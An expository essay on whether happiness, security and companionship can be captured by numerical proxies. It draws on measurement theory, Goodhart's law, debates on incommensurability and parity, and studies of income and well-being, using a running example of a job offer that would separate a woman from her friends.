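# The limits of numerical proxies for happiness, security and companionship

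## The argument in outline, and the terms it needs

A numerical proxy is a number that people use in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. Companies treat satisfaction scores as a sign of happiness, safety managers judge security by counting incidents, and loneliness researchers may ask people how many friends they have. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about how far such numbers can guide a decision. Some think happiness, security and companionship lack the structure needed for a number to represent them. Others point out that people who don't use numbers still have to make decisions, and usually rely on intuition.

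Suppose an employer in a distant city offers Maria a job that pays $15,000 a year more than her current one. Her closest friends live a few streets away, and if she moves she will see them perhaps three times a year. The salary is a number with a unit, so she can subtract her old salary from the new one, allow for tax and rent, and project the difference over ten years. She cannot do this with the friendships. She can count things related to them, such as how many friends she has, how many evenings a month she sees them, or the price of a train ticket, but none of these is the friendship itself, and she would struggle to say what one unit of it would be. When she compares the two options, she may favor the money simply because it is easier to calculate with, whether or not it matters more to her.

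### The terms

A *good* is something people want for its own sake, such as companionship, happiness or security. Maria's salary mostly isn't one, since she wants the money for what it will bring her, including some security. A *measure* is a procedure that assigns numbers to cases, such as a survey question or a count of evenings. This definition follows the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) took measurement in the broadest sense to be the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, philosophers have reached little consensus on a definition, and the physicist Norman Campbell did not count any procedure that yields only an order as measurement.

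A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a good that is harder to measure. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare as examples, and distinguishes several ways a proxy can simplify. It may leave out some of what matters, as a count of friends leaves out how close they are. It may cover everything that matters but weigh the parts crudely, as a list of pros and cons does when every item counts equally. Or it may measure something people don't value in itself but believe goes along with what they value, roughly as salary does when it stands in for happiness.

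A proxy becomes a *target* when people try to raise it or are rewarded for raising it. A patient's step count is only a measure when a doctor records it, but it becomes a target when the patient walks extra laps to reach ten thousand. Goodhart's law, a saying from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To *optimise* is to search for the option that scores highest under some rule that gives each option a value. *Validity* is the degree to which a measure tracks the thing it is meant to measure. Specialists dispute the finer points. *Measurement Theory*, a chapter on psychological testing, contrasts Samuel Messick's focus on whether psychologists draw appropriate inferences from test results with Michael Kane's focus on building an evidence-based argument for each use of a score. Both accounts require something to connect the score to what it represents.

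Even when a measure is valid, some arithmetic on its numbers may be meaningless. Finishing places in a race form an *ordinal scale*, whose numbers give only an order. The winner may have beaten the runner-up by a tenth of a second, and the runner-up may have beaten the third runner by a minute. If one team finishes first and fourth and another finishes second and third, their places add up to five each, whatever the gaps between their times. Temperature in degrees Celsius forms an *interval scale*, on which equal gaps between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, so the step from 10 to 15 degrees matches the step from 20 to 25. But the zero is arbitrary, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. Salary has a true zero as well as equal steps, so Maria can sensibly say that one job pays twice as much as another, but she can say at most that she is closer to one friend than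 to another.

Stevens sorted scales by how far someone could renumber the cases without losing information. An ordinal scale allows any renumbering that keeps the order. An interval scale allows only changes of the form *x′ = ax + b* with *a* positive, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Stretching an ordinal scale therefore leaves the middle case in the middle, but it can change which cases are above average. This is a problem for many questionnaires. When people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, nothing guarantees that the step from 5 to 6 represents the same change in opinion as the step from 6 to 7. Stevens thought that most scales psychologists used were ordinal and that averaging them was strictly improper, but he saw no good purpose in outlawing a practice that often led to fruitful results. Some statisticians dislike the whole scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson,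 in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. It is safest to treat the scale types as a warning about which conclusions need further support, not as a list of forbidden calculations.

### The argument and the reply to it

With these terms in place, the case against relying on numbers runs as follows.

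1. Many of the goods people pursue are qualitative: they have no agreed unit, and the differences that matter most are often differences of kind.
2. Nobody can optimise a qualitative good directly, because optimising requires a score and the good does not come with one.
3. People who want more of such a good therefore substitute a number for it.
4. The number omits part of the good.
5. Pursuing the number can therefore miss the good.

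Prospect's magazine essay *Why it's impossible to measure happiness* (2018) illustrates the first premise with personal experience. Its author, who writes philosophy for a living, reports that a good breakfast brings happiness more reliably than philosophy does, and that the work is sometimes satisfying but more often driven by dissatisfaction. Yet the author values philosophy most, and has no idea how to rate on a scale how much "better" it makes life. This one person's testimony shows that a happiness rating may leave out something the person prizes, but it doesn't rule out a better question that would capture it.

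Premise 2, that nobody can optimise a qualitative good directly, is too strong. To find the best of several options, a person only needs to rank them. If Maria can picture her life in each city and say which she prefers, she has found the best option without measuring anything. But if she can only rank the options separately on each good, she may not be able to choose. The new job ranks higher on pay and lower on friendship, and these rankings don't show how much pay is worth how much friendship. She needs either an overall judgement or a common scale, and people usually use proxies to provide the scale.

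The omission in premise 4 has a practical cause. In *The Limits of Data*, an essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Nguyen (2024) argues that people who share no background can exchange data only because someone has first removed the context. Nguyen, a philosophy professor, gives every student essay a long written evaluation as well as a grade. A registrar can average the grades from forty courses but not the comments, yet the student can learn what went wrong in the essay only from the comments. Planners make a related selection in cost-benefit analysis when they count the effects they can easily support with data, such as a new overpass's faster traffic, shorter journeys to work and increased downtown business.

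Stephen Downes, who writes on education, replied that this trade-off holds for data pooled from many people in many settings, but that data about one person in one setting can keep its context. He seems right about personal data. Maria, for example, could keep a diary of her evenings with friends and know exactly what each entry meant. But Premise 4 is much harder to avoid for a number that has to mean the same thing to strangers, such as a national well-being score or a company's incident rate.

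An omission does not always do damage. As Neth points out, maximizing the proxy sometimes maximizes the full value too. A runner who thinks only about finishing time may also get fit. The conclusion is that pursuing the number *can* miss the good. Whether it does depends on how much the omitted part matters and on what people give up to raise the number.

The reply to all this starts from what happens when the number is gone. If Maria crumples up her column of figures she still has to decide, and she will fall back on intuition, which has biases that psychologists have documented and which nobody else can easily check. A friend who looks over her sums might notice that she forgot the higher rent. The same friend can do little with "it feels right". The physicist Lord Kelvin held that knowledge one cannot express in numbers is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind", in a remark that the Stanford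 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* preserve. The economist F. Y. Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), offered a specific case of unaided reason falling short. Alfred Marshall and Léon Walras deduced mathematically that the equality of supply and demand, though necessary for a market price, is not sufficient to fix it. John Stuart Mill and William Thornton, reasoning without mathematics, came close to the result and never saw it. (Edgeworth's example favours mathematical reasoning more than it favours measurement, since the deduction needed no figures, but it does show that sensible people can miss things a formal method brings out.)

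Neth is critical of proxies but grants that people can use them to make decisions when the full value is too complicated to measure. Neth describes the choice between two accounts of value as a dilemma. A "broad" account, sensitive to everything that matters, is plausible, but nobody can write it down and use it, while a "narrow" one, such as money, is usable but leaves out most of what matters. Someone who defends numbers can accept all four premises and the conclusion and still recommend the narrow account, arguing that decisions made with it turn out better than decisions made by feel. This is consistent because the argument against numbers is about how the number compares with the good, while the defender is comparing it with what Maria would have done without it.

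### An old disagreement

Both positions are much older than surveys. In *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life*, the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle told students of ethics to seek only as much precision as the subject allows. He thought it as foolish to demand strict proofs from an orator as to accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician. Goods vary too much in their effects for exact rules, since wealth has ruined some people and courage others. So general claims about them hold only for the most part, and judging them well takes experience of life.

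Aristotle also separated quantities from qualities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that qualities such as health, justice and paleness allow for more and less but not for equality, which is close to the modern idea of an order without a unit. But he also counted hotness as a quality, and physicists eventually built thermometers, so the lack of a unit for happiness today is weak evidence that happiness could never have one.

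In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, set out a procedure for adding up pleasure and pain. He held that the value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Judging an act also requires considering the chance that the pleasure will lead to further pleasures and the chance that it will not lead to pains. Judging the act's effect on a community adds a seventh factor, the number of people affected. The legislator works out the balance of pleasure and pain for each of these people, then adds up the balances. Bentham did not expect anyone to carry out the whole process before every moral judgement or law, but he thought it should be kept in view as a standard, and that the more closely a decision followed it, the more exact the decision would be.

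In the same chapter, Bentham noticed that an ordinary price leaves out part of this list. The market value of an estate depends on how long the owner will hold it, how certain the possession is and how soon it begins. Buyers never consider how intense the owner's pleasure will be, because that depends on what each owner does with the land. Maria's salary leaves out the same thing, since the amount offered is the same for anyone who takes the job, however much the money would add to that person's life.

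Mill objected in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that it would be absurd to consider quality in everything else but ignore it in pleasure. His test for comparing two pleasures was to ask people who know both. If almost all of them prefer one, it is the more desirable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is superior in quality, and no rate of exchange exists between the two. Mill also made a less famous point that probably matters more for proxies. Because pains and pleasures are not all of one kind, even when the question is which of two pains is sharper, only people who have felt both can say. On that view, the quantities in Bentham's sum come from experienced judgement, which is harder than the arithmetic that follows.

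Textbooks tend to overstate the contrast between Bentham and Mill. Vergara (2011), in *Bentham and Mill on the “Quality” of Pleasures*, shows that Bentham never wrote the often-quoted line "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry" (push-pin was a children's game). In the original passage, Bentham writes of value, not quantity, and discusses what the game and the arts contribute to society. He counts it in push-pin's favour that anyone can play. Elsewhere he explained that "quantity" was too narrow a word for what the calculation had to include.

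Edgeworth tried to supply the unit that Bentham had left out. On his account, utility has three dimensions: the number of people, time and intensity. We can measure the first two with a census and a clock, but intensity is harder. As its unit, Edgeworth proposed the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and he held that all such increases count as equal. He argued that if someone preferred one barely noticeable increase to another, the preferred one would have to be more pleasurable, and would then contain at least two noticeable steps rather than one. He admitted that this was no proof and compared the assumption to a first principle of probability, the rule that people treat cases as equally likely when they see no difference between them.

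Edgeworth then imagined a "hedonimeter", a perfect instrument that would plot a person's pleasure from moment to moment. The area under the curve between two dates would be that person's happiness over the period, and adding the areas for everyone would give the total. Edgeworth thought the study of pleasure might be where the study of heat was before it became exact. No such instrument existed, but the same book contains a more modest position that doesn't need one. "We cannot count the golden sands of life", Edgeworth wrote, but people can observe that there is more happiness here and less there. To find a maximum, they need to know only whether a quantity is still rising or has begun to fall, not its exact size. This is a good answer to the claim that people can't optimise without numbers, but it works only where someone can already tell whether happiness as a whole is rising or falling.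 Maria's difficulty is that one good rises while another falls.

### Which premises are philosophical

Whether happiness, security and companionship are qualitative is mainly a philosophical question, although the history of temperature suggests that new instruments can change the answer. The claim that nobody can optimise a qualitative good directly is also conceptual. It depends on what optimising requires and on how much can be done with a ranking that has no unit.

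The claim that people substitute numbers for happiness, security and companionship is about behaviour, so anyone can check it by watching how firms, governments and individuals make decisions. The claim that a number omits part of the good needs both conceptual and empirical work, because someone has to say what the good includes before a study can test how well the number tracks it. If the number does omit something valuable, it follows almost entirely from logic that pursuing the number *could* miss the good. We need evidence to establish how often that happens, how badly, and whether people who decide without numbers do worse, as defenders of the numbers claim.

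## Whether happiness, security and companionship are quantities

Someone who calls happiness or friendship "too fuzzy to optimise" could mean any of four things, and each has different consequences for people who want to use numbers.

One possible objection to treating happiness, security and companionship as quantities is that they are *vague*, meaning they have borderline cases. Nobody can say exactly how many evenings alone make a person lonely. This alone is a minor problem, since "tall" is vague too and doctors still measure height in centimetres. It becomes more serious when comparisons are also vague, so that nobody can say whether a person would be lonelier in a new city than she is now.

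A good such as companionship may have several dimensions. Companionship includes how often friends meet, how well they know each other and whether they would help in a crisis. Security depends on how likely a loss is and how bad it would be, and perhaps also on how safe people feel. If one option does better on some dimension and no worse on the rest, people can tell that it is better without a formula. When each option does better on a different dimension, people have to decide how much each dimension matters. This can be hard, but people do it when they choose between flats that differ in rent, size and location.

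A stronger complaint is that the dimensions are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common unit of value can measure them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers use the word to mean only that nobody can say how much better one option is than another. Others, including the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, mean that neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Only this second, stronger claim implies that the options have no ranking, and such a pair can be called *unranked*.

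Finally, the choice may change what the chooser values. Maria might have one clear ranking before she moves and a different clear ranking five years later, with no obvious way to decide which should count.

### What a utility function proves

In reply to the claim that happiness cannot be quantified, an economist may cite a theorem that Gérard Debreu proved in 1954. Debreu showed that a person's preferences over options that can be described by amounts of a few things always have a *utility function* if they are complete, transitive and continuous. A utility function is a rule *u* that gives each option a number, so that *u(x) ≥ u(y)* exactly when the person finds *x* at least as good as *y*. Preferences are *complete* if, given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if, whenever the person finds *x* at least as good as *y* and *y* at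 least as good as *z*, the person also finds *x* at least as good as *z*. They are *continuous* if a small enough change to the options never reverses a definite preference.

In simple cases Maria could build the function herself. Suppose she always wants more money if nothing else changes, and that some change in salary would make up for any change in how much she sees her friends. To score a life in the new city, she asks what salary would make her present life, with her friends nearby, exactly as good. Her present life would be better than the new one at a very high salary and worse at a very low one. Because her preferences are complete, she can compare the two lives at every salary in between. Because they are continuous, she is indifferent at one of those salaries, which becomes the score. Transitivity then guarantees that whenever one life scores higher than another, she prefers it.

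This is a real answer to "it cannot be quantified". Maria now has a number that takes her friendships into account, although nobody has measured a friendship. But it gives her no help in choosing, because she had to know her preferences before she could work out the scores. The scale is also only ordinal, since she could square every score and the new list would represent her preferences equally well. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get an interval scale by adding preferences between gambles, but then Maria has to supply even more preferences, and the result still measures what she prefers and not how happy she is. (Whether the happiness scores people report in surveys form an interval scale is a separate, empirical question.)

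Mill's superior pleasures, which a person would not give up for any amount of a lower pleasure, violate the theorem's continuity condition. Suppose that Maria always prefers the life with more friendship, however small the difference, and considers money only to break ties. If friendship varies continuously, no utility function represents her preferences. Each level of friendship would need its own interval of numbers, from its score with a low salary to its score with a high one, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but a continuous range has more levels than there are fractions. Optimising can still be easy without a utility function. Maria would choose the life with the most friendship and, among equals, the one that pays best.

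Few people have preferences that strict. Completeness is the more doubtful condition, and the best-known argument against it needs only a small pay rise.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose that Maria has thought about both lives for weeks and finds neither of them better. The employer then adds $500 a year to the offer, and she still doesn't find the move better than staying. The argument runs:

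1. Moving is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Moving with the extra $500 is better than moving without it.
3. Moving with the extra $500 is not better than staying.
4. Therefore moving and staying are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other. The extra $500 improves moving but doesn't make it better than staying, so the two options weren't equally good. If Maria had a utility function, it would have to give moving and staying the same score to satisfy premise 1. Adding $500 would then raise the score for moving above the score for staying, which would make premise 3 false. Wlodek Rabinowicz explains in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that even ordinal numbers can't represent how two such options compare. He writes elsewhere that a more complex representation, such as a list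 of several numbers for each option, may still be possible.

Raz's version of the argument compares a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

The obvious objection is that Maria simply doesn't know which life is better. One of them may be better, or they may be exactly equal, and she can't tell. The philosopher Ruth Chang tries to block this objection with a case that leaves nothing to find out. In Chang (2002), *The Possibility of Parity*, a person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. The drinker seems to be the authority on what tastes better to the drinker, so it is hard to see what fact could be missing. (Jeff McMahan suggested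 one: by the time the person tries the tea, the memory of the coffee may have faded. Chang's answer was to switch to two dresses that a person can see side by side.)

As Chang admits, a sceptic could accept all this about drinks and still deny it about careers. Maria has never lived in the new city, and ignorance explains much of her difficulty. Chang therefore offers an abstract version that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular case. Chang considers the same job at every possible salary. It is better than staying if the salary is high enough, and worse if the salary is low enough. Chang also assumes that a single dollar can never turn a worse option into a better one when the options are so different. Then at some salary in between, the job must be neither better nor worse than staying. If the two were exactly equal there, fifty cents more would make the job better and fifty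 cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would have made the difference. At that salary, then, the two are unranked. The argument rests on the assumption about the dollar, which someone who believes in an exact tipping point will reject.

### A fourth relation or a blurred line

Most philosophers who accept the small-improvement argument have concluded that the options cannot be compared. Chang objects that this assumes "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. She argues for a fourth relation, being *on a par*.

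Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose that Mozart is not more creative than Michelangelo, less creative or equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, and ends with a hopeless one whom Chang names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, because he is far more creative. Chang then claims that one small difference in one respect cannot turn two comparable things into incomparable ones. If that is right, Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo. The two artists are therefore comparable, although none of the three relations holds between them.

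Chang limits the claim to cases where people can balance one respect against another. Suppose that two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one state of affairs, and 9 and 10 in another. If one state is better than another only when someone gains and nobody loses, these states are incomparable. Raising the first person's well-being in the second state from 9 to 10 makes that state better, so here a small change is enough to make the states comparable.

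The argument looks a lot like the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which someone removes grains of sand one at a time and never finds the one whose removal turns a heap into a non-heap. Chang replies that "heap" applies in degrees, whereas two things seem to be either comparable or not. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this defence fails and that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". This objection seems strong, because anyone who doubts that there is a sharp last grain can likewise doubt that there is a sharp last sculptor.

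If parity exists, a natural way to keep using numbers is to give each option a range instead of a single score, but Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, with a mathematical proof, that such ranges cannot represent parity. Suppose moving scores 40 to 60 and staying scores 45 to 65. If moving came with a small pay rise, its range would still overlap the range for staying. But it would also overlap the range for moving without the pay rise, although moving with the pay rise is plainly better.

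The philosopher John Broome thinks that no fourth relation is needed, because "better" is vague. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he compares a reddish orange with a band of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, those near the purple end are definitely not, and those in between are borderline. Someone could make "redder" precise by drawing a line anywhere in the borderline zone, and a claim is definitely true only if it is true wherever the line is drawn. On this view, there are many acceptable ways of making "better" precise, and each gives a complete ranking of Maria's options. Some rank moving above staying, others rank staying above moving, and $500 is too little to make them agree.

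Broome once rested his case on the general principle that if *X* is definitely not better than *Y*, but it is not definite that *Y* isn't better than *X*, then *Y* is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who prefers large countries for holidays and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large, but also that China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large.

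His newer argument uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. Suppose the student turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain on Monday and accepts a more dangerous one on Tuesday. If staying is unranked against both passages, neither choice was wrong, yet he has ended up with the dangerous passage when he could have had the safe one. Vagueness explains what went wrong, because on any precise ranking he made a mistake on one of the two days, even if nobody can say which. He was wrong on Monday if the safe passage is better than staying; otherwise staying is better than the dangerous passage, and he was wrong on Tuesday. Maria would be in the same position if she turned down a job with a $15,000 raise and accepted the same job a month later with a $12,000 raise.

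In her chapter of the same book, Chang replies that people can settle borderline cases by decree, but not hard choices. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, someone can decide to call him bald, and nothing remains to argue about. If Maria decides to call the new job "better", she still has to ask whether it is. This describes well how hard choices feel, though Broome could say that people keep arguing because the stakes are high.

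Broome's view is more useful to someone with a spreadsheet. Maria can score her options with several defensible sets of weights. If moving scores highest under all of them, it is better. If the highest-scoring option keeps changing, her weights don't determine which option is better.

### Refusing to put a price on a friend

Raz has a different reason for thinking that companionship and money are incommensurable. He imagines someone being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz explains this by what the exchange would symbolise. He holds that a "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations". On this account, people willing to name a price have chosen a kind of life that may be fulfilling in many ways but leaves them unable to have real companionship.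 Raz does not say that companionship is worth more than money, because that would make everyone who gives up company for money irrational.

But friends do trade time together for money. Maria might visit a friend when the train costs $120 and stay at home when it costs $180, and an economist could infer that a visit is worth between $120 and $180 to her. Her friend would probably understand if she stayed at home because of the fare. The friend would be much less understanding if a stranger had paid Maria $180 to stay away, although Maria would have missed the same evening for the same amount of money. Raz's argument accounts for this well, because the price an economist infers from Maria's train journeys is not a price she would accept to stay away.

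The argument rules out little. Maria can refuse to sell an evening with her friend and still rank whole lives that contain different amounts of money and friendship. Chang also points out that a feeble example of one good is nearly always comparable with a splendid example of another. Few people, for instance, would struggle to choose between coffee once a year with a former colleague and enough money to pay for a parent's care. She also objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. He does, but this may not matter much to Maria, who already takes part in the relevant ones.

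The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that if the only way to save a dying mother were to give up a friendship, most people would ask what they owed to each person, not which relationship had more value. Chang answers that people sometimes need to compare the value of their options anyway. Maria's decision seems to be one of these cases, because she doesn't owe it to anyone to stay or to go.

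### Choosing when the ranking has gaps

The economist Amartya Sen showed that an incomplete ranking can still guide a choice. In Sen, *Reason and Justice*, an *optimal* option is one that is at least as good as every other, while a *maximal* option is one that is not worse than any other. When the ranking is complete, these are the same. When it has gaps, they come apart. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, writes the maximal options in a set *S* as

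*M(S, ≻) = {x ∈ S | for all y ∈ S: y ⊁ x}*

where *y ≻ x* means that *y* is strictly better than *x*. Suppose that Maria can stay, move, or move with an extra $500, and that staying is unranked against both versions of the move. No option is optimal, because none is at least as good as all the others. But two are maximal: staying, and moving with the extra money. She can cross out moving without it. As long as her preferences don't run in a circle, a finite list of options always contains at least one that nothing beats.

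In the old story, Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks. Sen prefers to think that it could not rank them and died waiting for an optimal choice, since an indifferent ass would have lost nothing by eating from either. Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people often have to act before they have finished judging. Maria's offer, for example, will expire whether or not she has made up her mind.

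Sen's rule narrows the list of options but provides no way to choose among those that remain. Raz and Chang think the will can play a part in this choice. Chang argues that a person can create a new reason by committing to one option, so if Maria commits herself to her friends, she has a reason to stay that she didn't have before. This would also protect her from accepting the $12,000 offer later. Broome objects that people can choose without committing to anything, and are then no better protected against accepting such an offer.

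In a version of Caspar Hare's puzzle, Maria must choose between two tickets on the same coin toss. The first gives her the move plus $500 on heads, and her present life plus $500 on tails. The second gives her just her present life on heads, and just the move on tails. However the coin lands, the first ticket's result is not better than the second's. Yet both tickets give her an even chance of each life, and only the first adds $500. Hare argues that she should take the first ticket, which seems right. If so, comparing the tickets one result at a time can lead Maria to miss an improvement that is obvious when she considers the whole gamble.

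### Choices that change the chooser

All of this assumes that Maria has one set of values, even if it has gaps. The philosopher L. A. Paul questions that assumption in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. The standard example is having a first child, and Paul's more playful one is becoming a vampire. As the statistician Petrovich retells it in a review, non-vampires find the idea of drinking blood repulsive, while vampires report being very happy.

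The theorem about utility functions doesn't help here, even if all its conditions hold. The person has a complete ranking that puts staying human first before the change, and another that puts being a vampire first after it. Each ranking has a utility function, but neither function shows which of the two to maximise. Paul suggests that people can choose according to whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. That gives them a reason, but it would justify becoming a vampire as easily as becoming a parent.

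Paul's problem comes in degrees. Maria has moved house before and knows what it is like to miss people, so she can imagine a good deal of her new life. Still, after five years of demanding work she might care more about her career and less about her old friends, and be glad that she left. If she would also be glad to have stayed, then asking which choice she would later approve of does not settle anything. (How well people predict their own feelings is a matter for the studies of unaided judgement.)

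In *Wild Problems* (2022), the economist Russ Roberts argues that measurement and calculation cannot solve questions such as whom to marry, whether to have children and where to live. He contrasts these "wild" problems with "tame" ones, such as finding the fastest route to work, where data steadily improve the answer. His main example is Charles Darwin, who listed the advantages and disadvantages of marriage and wrote "marry" three times at the bottom, even though the disadvantages seemed to outweigh the advantages.

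Roberts had already made part of the case in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Russ Roberts on whether it's more effective to help strangers* (2020). He said that if asked to rate how glad he was to have four children, he would answer 11 out of 10. But he thought the number missed the point, because parenthood has too many good and bad sides to fit into a single number, or *scalar*. He compared parenthood to a *matrix*, a table of numbers. He also thought that most parents are glad they had children because of who they became, not because the joys outweighed burdens such as changing nappies.

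These objections are separate, and the one about identity is much stronger. A table of numbers describes a good with several dimensions, and people choose between such goods every day. Petrovich quotes Roberts as writing that the word "best" implies a scalar, but it only requires a ranking. To show that there is no best life partner, Roberts would need to argue, as he does in his point about identity, that the ranking has gaps or that marriage will change it.

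Roberts also distrusts averages. Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, imagines a survey in which childless people in their thirties are happier than parents that age. A reader would not know how respondents had understood the question, whether their reasons applied to the reader, or how they would feel as grandparents. These are good reasons not to base the choice on the survey alone, but they don't make it worthless. If most people who made a certain choice regretted it, a careful person would want to know.

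Roberts advises people to "privilege" their principles rather than calculate. That means deciding what kind of person to be and refusing to trade that away. The advice works well for temptations such as keeping a lost wallet, but less well for Maria, whose principles include both loyalty to her friends and providing for herself.

### Two defences of numbers

Jacob Falkovich, who writes the blog Putanumonit, replied to the 2020 interview. He had compared the people he was dating in a spreadsheet, and he said that filling in the columns helped him more than the answer did, because he had to work out what he valued in a relationship rather than what other people expected him to value. In his view, numbers make people legible to themselves but also to others, which can expose them to blame. If a host calculates the risk of catching COVID at a dinner and a guest falls ill, people will blame the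 host more than if there had been no calculation, even though the calculation made nobody less safe. Falkovich suspected that Roberts was really worried about this kind of blame, but that suspicion does not answer Roberts's argument.

The point about self-knowledge is better, and it doesn't require the scores to be accurate. The Independent Review's *Wild Problems* (2023), a favourable review of Roberts's book, cites the poet Piet Hein's advice to toss a coin when undecided, because disappointment at the result may show the chooser what they were hoping for. Maria can use a spreadsheet the same way. If the move scores higher and she is disappointed, she has either left something out or given it too little weight. But she can only discover what she values now, because the columns cannot include what she will come to care about after she has moved.

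Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant, goes further in *How to Measure Anything* (2007), arguing that everything can be measured, because to measure something is to reduce uncertainty about it through observation, not to find its exact value. The first few observations are usually the most valuable because they remove the most uncertainty. His "rule of five" applies this to a small sample. Suppose Maria picks five people at random from all those who made the same move for the same employer, and asks how often they see their old friends. They answer two, three, three, five and nine times a year. Before she asks, the chance that all five are above the group's median is (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, and the chance that all five are below it is the same. That leaves a 30 in 32 chance, or about 94%, that the median will fall between her lowest and highest answers.

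Hubbard's view answers the complaint about vagueness better than it answers the other three. Before Maria can observe anything, she has to replace "staying close" with something she could notice, such as whether a friend would still call her in a crisis. This clarification is what deals with the vagueness, since counting a borderline man's hairs cannot settle whether he is bald. Hubbard's method also helps with goods that have several dimensions, because Maria can reduce her uncertainty about each one, but she has to decide the weights herself. If she learns that she will probably see her friends between two and nine times a year, she still has to judge whether that is enough, given an extra $15,000, and she may judge it differently once she has gone.

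## How happiness becomes a score, and what the score supports

The simplest way to reduce uncertainty about happiness, as Hubbard recommends, is to ask people for a number. The UK's statistics office asks adults "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" and records an answer from 0 to 10. If Maria answers 7, statisticians average her answer with thousands of others, and officials may use the average to compare towns or choose which projects to fund. Each step relies on assumptions, some much safer than others.

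### From a feeling to an average

Maria can report how satisfied she is only if her satisfaction comes in amounts. Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, calls this condition phenomenal cardinality. Plant thinks introspection supports it, since it makes sense to say that a bath of sulphuric acid would feel at least twice as bad as a stubbed toe. That seems right for pain, but it is less obvious for satisfaction with a whole life, which is a judgement and may have no felt intensity.

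Maria must also understand the question as the researcher intends it. If it asks about her satisfaction with life but she answers about a bad day at work, her number measures her mood.

Next Maria has to turn her judgement into a number, and nobody tells her what 0 and 10 stand for or how far apart the numbers are. Anyone who averages her answer with other people's therefore assumes that the steps on her scale are equal, that she will use the same scale next year, and that other people use it too. Plant compares people's scales to measuring sticks, which may be bent, change length over time or differ in length between people. Maria also has to round, so a satisfaction of 7.4 becomes a 7, but this does little harm because about as many people round up as round down.

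Averaging scores treats one point as the same amount of satisfaction anywhere on the scale and for everyone. A researcher can say that a policy raised satisfaction more in Leeds than in Bristol only if a point represents the same amount in both cities. Saying that people in Leeds are more satisfied than people in Bristol also requires a score of 7 to represent the same level of satisfaction in both.

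### Which happiness the question is about

Researchers use "happiness" for at least three things. *Momentary feeling* is how good or bad someone feels at a given time. *Life satisfaction* is a judgement about life as a whole, and Maria could rate hers highly on a miserable afternoon. *Flourishing*, the kind of happiness Aristotle had in mind, is broader and covers whether a life contains things such as purpose, close relationships and the use of one's abilities. The philosopher who wrote about breakfast for Prospect might score low on momentary feeling while working but high on flourishing. But anyone who wants a single score for flourishing has to choose its components and decide how much each counts, and so faces the same difficulty Maria had in weighing money against friendship.

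A long dispute about income shows how much the choice of measure matters. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton published the first study in 2010, using more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of US residents. Gallup asked people whether they had experienced feelings such as enjoyment, worry or sadness during "a lot of the day yesterday", and they answered yes or no. The average score for these feelings rose with household income up to about $75,000 a year, the midpoint of an income band that ran from $60,000 to $90,000, and then levelled off. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness*, a later study, notes that people's evaluations of their lives kept rising with income above that level.

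Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000*, measured feelings differently and found no levelling off. More than 33,000 employed US adults answered the question "How do you feel right now?" on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, by choosing a point on a continuous line from "Very bad" to "Very good". Asking so often could affect the answers, since some experiments have found that monitoring happiness can lower it. Average happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain in happiness, both below and above $80,000.

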